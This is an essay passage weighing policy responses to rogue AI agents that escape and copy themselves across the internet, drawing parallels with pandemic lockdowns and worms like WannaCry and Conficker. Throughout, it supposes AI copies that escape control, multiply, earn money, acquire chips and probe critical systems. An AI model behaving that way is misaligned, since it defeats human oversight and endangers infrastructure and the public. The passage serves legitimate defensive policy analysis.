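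Installing a fix now often takes longer than finding the flaw. The WannaCry worm disrupted about a third of England's National Health Service trusts in May 2017, although Microsoft had published the fix two months earlier. Equipment in power stations and waterworks can run for decades, and operators may have to shut it down to update it. Early access to strong models helps them little if they wait until the next planned shutdown to install the fixes.

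Delay helps the defenders against copies that have already escaped. A copy that escapes today is a fixed version of a model, and within a year the defenders should have a better one. The copy could try to replace itself with a newer downloadable model, but the best of those trail the leading companies' models by some months. Delay helps less against the threat as a whole, because people will keep building new models that could escape.

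### What suppression would cost

Shutting down the internet would be equivalent to a lockdown. Vermeer doubts that the United States could do it alone, because the network has no central off switch and many of the companies that carry its traffic are abroad. Even a successful shutdown would contain the AI without eradicating it, and people would have to organise the clean-up without the internet.

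Shutting down the internet to stop a spreading AI would also disable much of what the shutdown was meant to protect. Vermeer lists industrial controls, finance, public safety and traffic control among the functions that depend on the network. WannaCry showed the problem on a small scale. More than half of the health trusts it disrupted had no infection, and some of these had switched off their own systems as a precaution. The 2020 lockdowns at least kept the virus away from the people they were meant to protect, while an internet shutdown would disrupt hospitals and payment networks on the first day.

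The nuclear option is worse because covering the contiguous United States with a strong electromagnetic pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, the walls of data centres would weaken the effect, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack. Vermeer found it more promising to send AI programs to hunt the rogue AI, though this is speculative and those programs might also get out of control. A modest precedent is Welchia, a worm released in August 2003 that removed another worm called Blaster and installed Microsoft's fix. It produced so much traffic that it clogged networks, including the US Navy's.

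Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre or separating its network from others, but thought they would probably be essential. Like testing, tracing and isolation, these measures depend on someone finding the infection first. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. If each copy made one more a day and nobody noticed for ten days, one copy would become about a thousand.

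Officials would also have to know what they were fighting. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack, and correct attribution emerged as a key need. About a week passed in the scenario before RAND told the players that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. If every agent, including each new copy, copied itself once a day, there would be 128 times as many after a week.

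Measures that apply before any AI escapes burden the public much less than later ones, just as New Zealand could keep its lockdown short by starting early. Monitoring AI agents inside AI companies, and stopping the ones that misbehave, places almost no burden on the public. Limits on which models companies may release are a greater burden because they also keep useful models from honest users, including defenders. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* sets out the drawbacks of such restrictions and argues for resilience instead, though it acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience.

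### The best case for each strategy

The case for focused defence begins with models that anyone can download. Nobody can recall them, and users can strip out their safety training, so strict control of the leading companies would not stop a criminal or a hostile government from releasing a self-copying agent. The commentary *Hardening against AI takeover* is sceptical of RAND's plan but acknowledges that hardening protects against AI from any source. Hardening is useful even if no AI ever escapes, because human hackers exploit the same weaknesses.

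The world has also lived with computer infections it could not eradicate. Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten found that nearly a million computers still carried the Conficker worm six years after defenders took over the addresses it used to receive orders. Its makers had abandoned it, and national clean-up campaigns had no visible effect. If spreading AI were similarly limited, so that it had few chips and used most of them to keep itself running, tolerating it might be sensible. In that case, a government would do more harm by shutting down networks to remove the last copies than by leaving them alone.

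Supporters of suppression can answer that Conficker was harmless because nobody was using it, whereas a capable AI could direct itself. An infected 25-year-old usually recovers within two weeks and is then less of a danger to others, but a machine that an AI has taken over stays dangerous until someone cleans it. Until then, the AI can earn money, acquire more chips and search for flaws in the systems on the list. Shielding people for six months was hard even with an end in sight. Focused defence against AI would have to continue indefinitely, and one successful attack in any year would be enough to defeat it.

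This argument is strongest before an escape and weakens as copies multiply. If there are a few dozen copies in known data centres, removing them causes little disruption and the 100 key systems are never tested. If there are a million hidden copies, the only measures that could reach them all might do as much damage as the AI. A government might therefore reasonably favour suppression early and focused defence later. Similarly, the Memorandum's approach was easier for New Zealand in March 2020 than for Britain that October.

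Defenders of key systems can also test their protections safely before relying on them. Public health officials in 2020 could not deliberately expose care homes to the virus to find out how well shielding worked, so they had to infer this from deaths. Engineers can build a replica of a power station's control system, let the strongest available models attack it a thousand times and count the breaches. The result would be a poor guide to the risk from future models, but it would show whether a system's risk today is closer to 2% or to 0.1%.
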